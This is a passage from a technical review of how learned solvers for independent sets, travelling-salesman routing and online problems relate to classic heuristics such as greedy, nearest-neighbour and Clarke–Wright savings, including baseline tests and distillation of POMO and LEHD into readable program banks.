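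One entry in the main results table seems to contradict this, but it is probably wrong. For graphs with 300 vertices and an average degree of 10, the table lists set sizes of 77.50 for greedy and 88.62 for LTFT, which would put LTFT 14% ahead. The appendix implies that greedy found 91.62 vertices, which would put LTFT 3% behind. The appendix figure is more plausible because greedy's sets contain about 30% of the vertices on the larger graphs with the same average degree, and 30% of 300 is 90.

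With an agreement rate of 85%, LTFT still departs from greedy about 22 times in a run of 150 choices. These departures don't produce larger sets, which we would expect if LTFT had learned when greedy choices are short-sighted. Wu and colleagues found that LTFT does worse than greedy on the graphs where it follows greedy less often. Some departures may be due to chance, because LTFT draws its choices at random from the probabilities the network assigns. Checking how often the vertex with the highest probability also has the smallest degree would remove this randomness from the comparison.

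### Serialization

ReduMIS, which repeatedly adds and removes vertices, and one-shot solvers such as DIFUSCO produce no sequence of choices to compare with greedy's. Wu and colleagues construct a sequence from the finished set instead, which they call serialization:

1. Among the solution's remaining vertices, take one with the smallest degree in the remaining graph.
2. Count the round as agreement if no other vertex in the remaining graph has a smaller degree, because greedy could then have made the same choice.
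3. Delete the vertex and its neighbours, recount the degrees, and repeat until none of the solution's vertices remain.

Consider a graph with seven vertices: a, three b's and three c's. Edges join a to every b, every b to every c, and the c's to one another. The degrees are then 3 for a, 4 for each b and 5 for each c. Greedy picks a, which rules out all the b's, and then one c, for a set of two. The best solution is the three b's, and serializing it gives:

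| Round | Remaining vertices | Smallest degree in the graph | Vertex taken | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all seven | 3 (vertex a) | first b, degree 4 | no |
| 2 | two b's | 0 | second b, degree 0 | yes |
| 3 | one b | 0 | third b, degree 0 | yes |

The best solution agrees with greedy in two rounds out of three, although it shares no vertex with the set that greedy finds.

Wu and colleagues broke ties at random, repeated the procedure 100 times for each solution and kept the order with the most agreement. They then divided the rounds into thirds. The solvers that found the largest sets were iSCO, a sampling method without a trained network, and the two versions of KaMIS. They showed the same pattern as the example, with low agreement in the first third and much higher agreement afterwards. LwD, the best learned solver on most of the random graphs, also showed this pattern. Like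 LTFT, it learned by trial, but it can add several vertices per step.

The table shows the average set sizes for graphs with 3,000 vertices and an average degree of 30. The local search, which ReduMIS already includes, tries to replace one vertex of the set with two others.

| Solver | Set size | After local search | General pattern of agreement with greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 451.88 | 456.12 | high throughout |
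| LTFT | 449.00 | 454.38 | high throughout |
| LwD | 473.25 | 474.00 | low early, high later |
| DIFUSCO | 413.38 | 442.75 | low throughout |
| ReduMIS | 493.13 | – | low early, high later |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the greedy heuristic is short-sighted at the start but very effective later. They suggest having a network choose a small first group of vertices and the greedy heuristic choose the rest.

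However, the analysis imposes this order, and ReduMIS and DIFUSCO never followed it. "Early" means early in the reconstruction, which itself prefers low-degree vertices and keeps the most greedy-like of 100 attempts. The one-shot solvers have no real order to check, but LwD's steps do, which allows a partial check. When Wu and colleagues kept that order and serialized only the vertices added within each step, agreement was lower overall but still rose from the first third to the last, so LwD does become more like greedy as it proceeds.

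Some of the late agreement also follows from the quality of the solution. In the last round, one solution vertex remains, perhaps with some vertices outside the solution. If the solver couldn't have added any more vertices, each of these other vertices must be adjacent to the last solution vertex and to no other vertex in the solution. If two of them were not adjacent to each other, they could replace the last solution vertex and make the set larger. So if local search can't improve the set, all the remaining vertices are adjacent to one another and have the same degree, and the last round must count as agreement.

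Later rounds are more constrained than earlier ones, which helps to explain why DIFUSCO, with little late agreement, gained 29 vertices from local search while LwD gained less than one. High late agreement may therefore indicate that a set is hard to improve without showing that the solver used degrees to find it.

### Replacing the network with random numbers

Another way to study a solver from the outside is to replace its network with something trivial and see whether the results change. Böther, Kißig and colleagues (2022) did this in *What's Wrong with Deep Learning in Tree Search for Combinatorial Optimization*, using Li, Chen and Koltun's well-known solver for independent sets. Its network estimates each vertex's probability of belonging to the best set, and a tree search then extends partial solutions by adding the most probable vertices first. The full version also uses local search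 and reductions from KaMIS. Reductions are rules that shrink the graph without losing the best solution.

With reductions and local search both switched on, random numbers worked as well as the network's probabilities. On 500 hard graphs made from SAT formulas, the average set had 426.25 vertices with the trained network and 426.48 with random numbers. The random version in this comparison also used a better rule for choosing which partial solution to extend next, so the figures don't isolate the network's effect. But Böther and colleagues report similar results across their datasets whenever both techniques were on.

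They conclude that the network did not learn a meaningful representation of the solutions. This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. Without the two techniques, random numbers gave slightly smaller sets than the network's output on small random graphs, so the output seems to have contained some useful information, though the full solver didn't need it. A probe might find degree or some other concept in this network, but that concept would not explain the full solver's good results.

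When Böther and colleagues ran the same test on LwD, replacing the network's output with random values, the solutions did become noticeably worse. They ran LwD without reductions or local search, so nothing else could make up for the loss. LwD's network therefore matters to its results, which makes LwD a better place than the tree search to look for learned concepts.

### Distance in place of a learned heatmap

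Several solvers for the travelling salesman problem also combine a network with a search. The network produces a heatmap, a set of scores estimating how likely the best tour is to connect each pair of cities directly. Guided by these scores, the search then improves a complete tour by replacing a few of its connections.

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, replaced the learned heatmap with SoftDist, which uses only distance:

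*score(i, j) = exp(−d(i, j)/τ), divided by the sum of exp(−d(i, k)/τ) over all cities k other than i*

The only parameter is τ, which they tuned by running the search on training instances. For 500 cities in a unit square, the best value was 0.0066, a little under a third of the typical distance from a city to its nearest neighbour. The score falls by a factor of about 2.7 with each additional 0.0066 of distance, so nearly all the weight goes to a few nearby cities.

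The table gives the optimality gap for each heatmap. The first three columns use the usual search settings. The last column uses the settings from UTSP, one of the learned solvers, and less than half the search time.

| Heatmap | 500 cities | 1,000 cities | 10,000 cities | 1,000 cities, UTSP settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIFUSCO | 0.51% | 1.18% | 2.77% | 1.56% |
| Att-GCN | 1.64% | 2.37% | 3.80% | 1.58% |
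| DIMES | 1.77% | 2.44% | 3.23% | 2.11% |
| UTSP | 3.41% | 4.40% | – | 1.65% |
| SoftDist | 1.44% | 2.20% | 3.13% | 1.73% |
| Equal score for every pair | – | – | – | 1.85% |

Under the usual settings, SoftDist beat every learned heatmap except DIFUSCO's. Under the UTSP settings, even a heatmap with no information came close to the learned ones and beat DIMES. Min (2024) replied in *Comment on paper* that learned heatmaps from unsupervised training still beat a tuned SoftDist on 1,000 cities. The last column supports this, but UTSP, which Min helped design, leads by only 0.08 percentage points.

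The comparison depends heavily on the search settings. *Beyond the Heatmap* (2024) tuned the search separately for each heatmap. With 500 cities, this reduced SoftDist's gap from 1.12% to 0.22% and DIFUSCO's from 0.20% to 0.09%. With 1,000 cities, the gap for the heatmap with no information fell from 5.49% to 1.06%. The paper reports that a simple heatmap based on each city's nearest neighbours can match or beat learned ones when the search is well tuned.

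So for most of these networks, good tours don't show that the network learned any concept beyond distance. DIFUSCO is the exception, because its heatmap did better than distance alone in all of these comparisons. To find out what else the heatmap contains, researchers would have to compare it directly with the one based on distance alone, for example by looking at connections that DIFUSCO scores highly even though both cities have several closer neighbours.

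In *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, Min and Gomes (2026) trained a network without solved examples to produce a complete tour in one pass, with no search or later improvement. Its tours were consistently shorter than nearest-neighbour tours on instances with 100, 200 and 500 cities. Min and Gomes argue that this shows the network has captured more than local geometry, because all the steps of a short tour must fit together.

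This result rules out a copy of the nearest-neighbour rule, and search can't explain it because the method uses none. It is weaker evidence about what the network learned instead. Part of the coordination is built into the design, because a standard matching algorithm turns the network's scores into an order that visits every city exactly once. The network also receives exp(−distance/s) as an input for each pair of cities, where s is a fixed scale. This is nearly the quantity that SoftDist uses. A natural next baseline would give these distance scores directly to the matching algorithm.

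### Problems whose best rule is known

For independent sets and tours, no one knows a fast rule that always finds the best solution, so a learned solver that departs from the greedy choice could be making a mistake or an improvement. *A New Dog Learns Old Tricks* (Kong, Liaw and colleagues, 2019) avoided this ambiguity by using online problems with known optimal or nearly optimal rules. In an online problem, the input arrives one item at a time, and the solver must decide about each item before seeing the next.

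One of their examples is the secretary problem, where candidates arrive in random order and the aim is to hire the best one. The optimal rule rejects the first 1/e of the candidates, about 37%, and then accepts the first one better than all before. It succeeds about 37% of the time. A network trained by trial and error on up to 100 candidates learned almost the same cut-off. Its success rate was 37.1%, compared with 37.3% for the optimal rule, and it did just as well with 2,000 candidates.

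The network's input made this easier, however. For each candidate, the network received only the fraction of candidates seen so far and a bit that was 1 if the candidate was the best yet and 0 otherwise. A sensible policy never accepts a candidate whose bit is 0, so the network only had to learn when to start accepting candidates whose bit is 1. It learned the right time, but the designers had already supplied the concept of "best so far" in the input.

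In a harder version, the network saw each candidate's value and the highest earlier value, and the range of values changed from one run to the next. The plotted policy again had a cut-off near 1/e, but the success rates differed:

| Candidates | Optimal rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| 20 | 37.6% | 36.6% |
| 50 | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 26.7% |

With 100 candidates, the learned policy had nearly the same cut-off as the optimal rule but succeeded over a quarter less often, so the two must differ in some other way. The policy may have trouble telling whether a candidate is slightly better than the previous best, since such close comparisons become more common as the number of candidates grows.

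Results on the online knapsack problem also depended on the network's input. In this problem, items with a value and a size arrive one by one, and the solver must fill a bag of limited capacity. A nearly optimal rule accepts items whose value per unit of size is above a threshold. On three standard versions, the learned policies had such a threshold and collected 96% to 97% of the rule's value. Kong and colleagues then mixed two kinds of instance that need different thresholds. Because the network used one threshold for both, it reached only 73% of the optimum. When they added a histogram of the items that had arrived so far to its input, it reached 95%.

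In the third problem, a solver assigns advertising slots to advertisers with limited budgets. In the simplest version, the best rule gives each slot to the interested advertiser with the largest share of budget left. The learned policy also favoured advertisers who had spent less, but it did not reproduce the exact trade-off. A policy with a coarser input, trained on 400 slots, still earned 84% of the rule's revenue when tested on a million slots.

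These results show that training by trial and error can find the main features of a classic rule, given the right information. They do not cover the harder task of building that information from the raw input, which the colouring network and NeuroSAT had to do. In *Learning combinatorial optimization algorithms over graphs* (2017), Khalil, Dai and colleagues trained networks to score the next step of a greedy method. Kong and colleagues contrast their own aim with that earlier work, which they describe as a search for new heuristics suited to particular kinds of graph. Close agreement with an old heuristic would be a disappointing result for that purpose.

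### Easy steps and decisive steps

An agreement rate gives every step the same weight, although a few steps often determine the result. In an extreme case from Wu and colleagues' data, graphs grow from 500 starting vertices with no edges between them to 3,000 vertices in total. ReduMIS found independent sets of 500 vertices on all of these graphs, whereas greedy averaged only 141. Yet on graphs of this type, most solvers' sets, when serialized, agreed with greedy in nearly 100% of rounds. One disagreement in 500 rounds lowers the rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but if it comes at the start, it can determine whether a solver finds the large set.

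Many other steps are too easy to be informative. If a vertex has at most one remaining neighbour, some largest independent set of the remaining graph contains it, because adding it, in place of its neighbour if necessary, can't make a set smaller. Reduction rules and the greedy heuristic both take such vertices, for different reasons. A fairer test of LTFT would count only rounds in which every remaining vertex has at least two neighbours.

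A similar problem would affect ReLCol, the colouring solver that chooses the order of the vertices. *Generating a Graph Colouring Heuristic with Deep Q-Learning and Graph Neural Networks* compares it with Brélaz's algorithm by the number of colours each uses. One could instead compare their choices by counting how often ReLCol picks a vertex with the highest saturation degree. But ReLCol automatically colours any vertex whose neighbours all have colours, since delaying it would not change the total number of colours. The network doesn't make those choices, so the count should leave them out.

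Even perfect agreement would not show that a network follows the heuristic's procedure. Choosing the vertex with the fewest remaining neighbours also leaves the most vertices available, so a network that estimated how many vertices each choice would leave available would make the same choices as one that counted neighbours. The 2-SAT network's answers were ambiguous in the same way.

We can learn more from choices alone by examining ties. When several vertices have the smallest degree, greedy picks one at random, and any of them counts as agreement. If LTFT also picks evenly among them, degree is probably all it uses in those rounds. If it consistently picks some more often, such as those whose neighbours have many neighbours of their own, it uses another quantity that doesn't show up in the agreement rate.

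## Distilling a learned solver into readable rules

Comparing a network with one heuristic at a time can reveal only matches with rules someone thought to test. Distillation searches for a readable model, called a surrogate, that makes the same choices as the network. If a few short programs made of known rules reproduce nearly all of a solver's decisions, those rules may describe what it learned. Shoham and colleagues wrote a textbook version of NeuroSAT but did not report running it. Because a distilled surrogate is a working solver, researchers can run it and measure how often it agrees with the original.

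### Recovering a known rule

*Algorithmic Concept-based Explainable Reasoning* (Georgiev, Barbiero and colleagues, 2021) tried a simple form of this idea on algorithms whose rules are already known. The researchers trained graph networks to imitate three classical algorithms step by step. They placed a concept bottleneck between the embeddings and the output, which is a small layer where each number represents one true-or-false statement about a vertex or edge. Because the output depends on the embeddings only through these statements, the researchers could convert the last part of the network into logical formulas.

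One of the algorithms was a parallel colouring heuristic by Jones and Plassmann. Every vertex starts with a random priority. In each round, an uncoloured vertex whose priority is higher than those of all its uncoloured neighbours takes the first colour that no neighbour has. Georgiev and colleagues chose seven concepts for this heuristic: whether the vertex has a colour, whether it has priority, and, for each of five colours, whether some neighbour has that colour. The formula they recovered for colour 2 amounts to this:

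*colour 2 if a neighbour has colour 1, no neighbour has colour 2, and the vertex either has a colour already or has priority*

The formula also works for vertices coloured in earlier rounds. A vertex takes colour 2 only if a neighbour already has colour 1. After that, none of its neighbours can take colour 2.

The networks were trained on graphs with 20 vertices, and the formulas were still about 99% accurate on graphs with 100. In four of five training runs, every formula was correct, and in the fifth, one formula had an extra clause. These runs included a penalty that encourages the network to use few concepts. Without the penalty, some formulas included irrelevant concepts or left out necessary ones, yet they were just as accurate. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that a recovered rule is the one that produced the data.

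The experiment shows that the method can find a known rule, but not that networks discover such rules on their own. The designers chose the concepts, gave the network the correct value of each one during training, and trained it on the heuristic's steps. GNN-GCP was trained with only a yes-or-no answer for each graph.

True-or-false concepts also can't express counts, so they can show whether a vertex's support is 0 but not how large it is. Georgiev and colleagues similarly left out shortest-path algorithms because the rules for those algorithms need sums and minima.

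### Programs, a router and a language model

In *Interpreting Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Evolving Programmatic Bottlenecks*, Duan, Guo and colleagues (2026) used whole programs as concepts and did not fix them in advance. They distilled POMO and LEHD, two of the routing networks that Zhang and colleagues had probed, on the travelling salesman problem and vehicle routing.

Their surrogate consists of a bank of short programs and a router. At each step, every program scores the available cities and converts its scores into probabilities. The router looks at the current state and gives each program a weight. The surrogate's probability of going to city a is then

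*P(a) = w1·V1(a) + w2·V2(a) + … + wM·VM(a)*

where V1(a) is the first program's probability for city a and w1 is that program's weight. Training tries to make P match T, the original solver's probabilities, by reducing the average over many steps of

*sum over all cities a of T(a) × log(T(a) / P(a))*

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. LEHD usually gives about 95% of its probability to a single city, so the loss depends mainly on how much probability the surrogate gives to that city.

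The router is a neural network, so ordinary gradient descent can train it. The programs are code, and a language model changes them in three ways:

1. **Rewriting.** For each program, the method collects steps where the router relied on the program but the solver preferred another city. The language model explains what went wrong and revises the code. If several revisions fail to reduce the loss on held-out data, it revises the program's written description and writes new code from that.
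2. **Adding.** When progress stalls, the method collects steps that every program gets wrong. The language model sorts them into types of failure and proposes a new program for each type.
3. **Dropping.** The method removes a program if the loss hardly rises without it.

Distilling LEHD on 100-city tours took 5,471 calls to the language model. The final banks for the travelling salesman problem had 14 programs for POMO and 11 for LEHD. POMO's bank for vehicle routing with 50 customers had 20 programs.

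### How closely the surrogates follow the solvers

The surrogates' first choice matched the solver's in 94% to 95% of steps on the travelling salesman problem and 85% to 87% on vehicle routing, where the solver must also decide when to return to the depot.

The nearest-neighbour rule is a useful baseline, since it alone matches about 83% of the steps in good tours. In one 100-city example, only 16 of 99 steps went to a city other than the nearest. If POMO and LEHD also choose the nearest city about 83% of the time, a surrogate that agrees with them on 94% to 95% of steps must match at least 65% to 70% of their other choices, which the simple rule misses. The surrogate still disagrees with them on five or six steps in a tour of 100 cities, and each disagreement can change the steps that follow.

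The table shows how much longer the surrogates' routes are than the original solver's on problems with 100 cities or customers. For comparison, it includes a decision tree and the better of two single programs written by coding agents.

| Solver and problem | Program bank | Single program | Decision tree | Program bank, with search | Single program, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, tours | 3.8% | 9.1% | 20.1% | 0.1% | 3.9% |
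| LEHD, tours | 2.6% | 9.6% | 20.1% | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| POMO, vehicle routing | 3.9% | 14.4% | 28.6% | 1.3% | 11.3% |
| LEHD, vehicle routing | 3.6% | 14.1% | 21.9% | 2.2% | 12.6% |

The columns without search are a better guide to how closely the rules match the learned solver, because search can make up for wrong choices. POMO's search builds routes from many starting points and keeps the best, while LEHD's repeatedly rebuilds parts of its route. LEHD's search cut the single program's gap on tours from 9.6% to 1.6% without making the program's rule any more like LEHD's.

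### What the rules look like

Many of POMO's distilled rules for tours change as the tour progresses. Early on, they favour peripheral or isolated cities, which would be expensive to come back for. Near the end, they give more weight to closing the tour cheaply. One program starts with this rule:

*score = 1.5 × distance from the centre + 0.5 × outward direction − 4 × distance from the current city*

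The first term is measured from the average position of the unvisited cities and scaled so that the farthest city gets 1. The second term is high for moves away from the centre. Moving a candidate from halfway out to the edge adds 0.75 to its score, enough to offset an extra distance of almost a fifth of the square's width. The rule is therefore a nearest-neighbour rule with a moderate preference for cities on the periphery.

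One of LEHD's programs includes one city beyond the candidate in its calculation. It adds the distance to the candidate, the distance from the candidate to a second city, and a fraction of the distance from the second city back to the start, using the second city that makes the total smallest. The fraction is 16% when 100 cities are unvisited and rises to 100% when two remain, at which point the total is exactly the length of the rest of the tour.

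In vehicle routing, many of the programs use Clarke–Wright savings, a classic quantity from the 1960s. The saving for two customers is the distance a vehicle avoids by visiting both on one trip:

*saving(i, j) = d(depot, i) + d(depot, j) − d(i, j)*

Duan and colleagues tracked how the router in POMO's surrogate weighted its programs as each vehicle filled. With plenty of capacity left, the most weight went to programs that work through one sector of the map around the depot. Midway, it shifted to programs that combine savings with closeness. With little capacity left, it shifted to programs that choose customers on the way back to the depot or return there immediately.

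### Expert-written rules do worse

These ingredients all look familiar, so a well-chosen set of textbook rules might reproduce the solvers just as well. Duan and colleagues tested this by training a router with a fixed bank of expert-written rules. Without search, the resulting routes were 6.6% to 24% longer than the solver's, compared with 2.6% to 3.9% for the evolved banks. POMO and LEHD therefore do not seem to be simply switching between standard rules, at least not the ones in that bank.

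The result doesn't show whether the expert rules are missing a concept that the solvers use or have the right concepts with the wrong weights. The evolved programs had an advantage because they were repeatedly adjusted to fit the solver's choices, and POMO's main bank for a later comparison contained 208 numerical coefficients.

That comparison, on tours of 100 cities, suggests that the weights and combinations matter a great deal. Duan and colleagues repeated the distillation with strict limits on the code. Each program could use at most two quantities from a short handwritten list, which included the distances to the current city and to the start, the distance to the nearest other unvisited city, and the local density of cities. Programs could have no more than 15 statements and one branch. One of them reads, in full:

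*score = −6 × distance from the current city + 1.5 × alignment with the current heading*

POMO's bank had 537 statements without the restriction and 51 with it, and its gap when using search rose from 0.03% to 0.58%. For LEHD, the code shrank from 419 statements to 49, and the gap rose from 0.17% to 0.33%. A few familiar quantities are therefore enough to come close to the solvers' results when search is available and a learned router combines the programs.

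A direct test would keep the expert-written rules but fit their coefficients to the solver's choices. If the gap fell to around 4%, the experts had the right concepts and lacked only the right coefficients.

### Changing the instance for both solvers

A surrogate can match a solver's choices without relying on the same concepts. To test for this, Duan and colleagues changed individual instances and compared how the surrogate and the original solver responded. They started with steps where both made the same choice and the surrogate's choice depended mainly on programs for one concept. The treatment weakened that concept's support for the chosen city, while the control was a change of the same size that left the support intact or strengthened it.

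The isolation test rotated the chosen city around the current one, keeping the distance between them the same. The treatment moved the chosen city towards its nearest unvisited neighbour, and the control moved it away. The surrogate's odds of choosing that city over the closest one were typically 1.7 times as high in the control as in the treatment. LEHD's odds were typically 4.3 times as high, so the surrogate, if anything, understates the effect. LEHD reacted in the predicted direction in 76% of cases. These results are good evidence that LEHD uses isolation or something that changes with it, such as the extra distance needed to return for the city later.

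Moving a city towards the centre of the unvisited cities, or moving a customer off the route back to the depot, also had the predicted effect on POMO. The first test defines a peripheral city by its distance from the centre, so it does not answer the question raised by the sparse autoencoder features of whether a solver recognises the convex hull.

A test of demand density had a different result. One program in POMO's vehicle-routing surrogate favours customers surrounded by a lot of unserved demand. Duan and colleagues shifted demand away from the area around the chosen customer without moving any customers. Compared with the control, the surrogate responded in the predicted direction in 97% of cases, but POMO did so in only 56%. This shift changed the surrogate's top choice in 43% of cases and POMO's in 10%.

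Something else probably led POMO to choose most of these customers, perhaps the number of customers nearby, which the intervention left unchanged. Without the test on POMO itself, the density rule would have looked as well supported as the isolation rule.

The researchers ran all these tests only on steps they selected because the surrogate relied on the concept there, so the results do not show how often POMO or LEHD relies on it across a whole route.

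Duan and colleagues also removed programs from the surrogate. When they removed the program with the largest weight at a given step, the surrogate's next choice changed in 94% of cases for POMO's tours, 98% for LEHD's tours and 65% for POMO's vehicle routes. Removing a different program at random changed the choice in less than 1% of cases. The weights therefore correctly identify the program behind each of the surrogate's choices. The test involves only the surrogate, so it provides no evidence about what POMO and LEHD compute.

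### How much the router decides

The router is the least readable part of the surrogate and may be doing much of the work. To weight a program, it compares a summary of the current state, q, with the average embedding of the cities that the program recommends. Suppose each program puts all its probability on one city, which is close to what the instructions for LEHD's programs ask for. The average is then just that city's embedding, h(a), and the surrogate's probability of choosing city a is proportional to

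*(number of programs that recommend a) × exp(q·h(a)/τ)*

where τ is a constant. POMO itself chooses cities in nearly this way, by comparing a summary of the current state with each city's embedding. The router for POMO's surrogate also uses an encoder of POMO's design. In this limiting case, the surrogate is close to a second POMO that can only choose from a shortlist supplied by the programs.

The next city in a good tour is almost always one of the few nearest unvisited cities, so fairly crude programs could produce a shortlist that contains it. The expert-written bank did poorly, so not every set of programs is good enough. But its rules may have failed because they recommended too few different cities, rather than because their reasoning was unlike the solver's.

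Changing only the router also has a large effect. With the same 14 programs and no search, a one-layer router left a gap of 16.3%, while deeper routers left gaps of 8.7% to 11.6%. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the router remains a black box.

A simple control could show how much the programs contribute. Its first program would always recommend the nearest unvisited city, its second the next nearest, and so on up to the fourteenth. If a router trained with this bank also agreed with POMO in about 95% of steps, we could infer almost nothing about the evolved rules from that level of agreement.

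### Where the vocabulary comes from

The language model had read about routing heuristics before it saw any of the solvers' choices, so it would probably describe any competent solver in terms of savings, sectors and closing costs, the terms people use for good routes. Duan and colleagues repeated two of the distillations with prompts that neither named nor described POMO or LEHD. The gaps were similar, at 3.3% compared with 2.9% originally for POMO's vehicle routes, and 2.5% compared with 2.6% for LEHD's tours. The good results therefore don't depend on what the model knows about these two networks, but as the researchers note, the model can still use its general knowledge of routing.

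Some of the vocabulary also came from the prompts, which included an instruction for the language model to be concrete about "distances, angles, tour-closing cost, cluster structure" when explaining a wrong choice. The presence of tour-closing cost in the distilled rules is therefore less significant than it seems.

The instructions may also explain a reported difference between the two solvers. Duan and colleagues found that POMO's rules for tours depend more on how far the tour has progressed, while LEHD's depend more on local geometry. But the programs for POMO received the tour's progress as an input. Those for LEHD did not, and the prompt warned against fixed thresholds for the number of remaining cities. The programs might therefore have differed this way even if the solvers had made identical choices. Giving both sets of programs the same inputs and instructions would remove the problem.

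Distilling an exact solver's choices with the same method would also help. If the resulting programs looked much like those for POMO and LEHD, the rules would describe good tours in general and reveal little about either network.

Different banks can fit the same solver about equally well, as the restricted and unrestricted ones did. Duan and colleagues also ran one distillation with three random seeds and reported similar agreement each time. They did not compare the rules from these runs, so it is unclear whether the same concepts would appear in each.

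### Where the surrogate and the solver part ways

Results on larger instances are the clearest evidence that POMO and its surrogate are different algorithms. Both learned from smaller problems, but on 500-city instances the surrogate's tours were about 14% shorter than POMO's. LEHD's surrogate, however, produced tours 3% to 5% longer than LEHD's. Duan and colleagues suggest that POMO learned patterns specific to the size of its training instances, and that explicit programs filter these out. The shortlist may be part of the reason, since nearly all the programs favour nearby cities, which prevents the router from making the worst jumps.

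*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) similarly reports that simplified versions of other networks behaved much like the originals on familiar data but less so on new kinds of data. On the new data, the simplified model often did worse than the original, whereas POMO's surrogate does better. Either way, a description that fits a network on its training distribution can wrongly predict the network's behavior elsewhere.

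The surrogate can still be useful as a solver. On instances where all the cities lie in a thin diagonal band, both POMO and its surrogate do badly. A good tour goes out along one side of the band and back along the other, but none of the 14 programs saves any cities for the way back. Duan and colleagues added three programs that do and adjusted the others, without changing the router. The surrogate's tours went from 24% longer than those of the classical solver LKH to 7% longer, and the number of cities it left for the return rose from 15 to 41, close to LKH's 42. Adding the same rule to POMO's scores helped less. The repair shows that the researchers understood why the surrogate failed, but POMO may fail for a different reason, because many solvers that prefer nearby cities would struggle on such a band.

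In *Teacher-Aware Evolution of Heuristic Programs from Learned Optimization Policies*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) also have a language model write programs with LEHD or another learned solver as a guide, but they choose the final program by the quality of its solutions, not by how closely it matches the solver. On small job-shop scheduling problems, where the aim is to finish a set of jobs as early as possible, their program's schedules were about 6% shorter than those of the network that guided it. Such a program may contain good ideas from the network, but its success is not evidence that the network follows the same rule.

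Duan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that the surrogate's explanations "do not establish the teacher's internal reasoning", where the teacher is the original solver. *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a mechanism missing from a surrogate may still exist in the original. LEHD is a likely example. Askari and colleagues changed LEHD's next choice by altering the embeddings of cities up to five steps ahead, but the lookahead program distilled from it considers only one city beyond the candidate.
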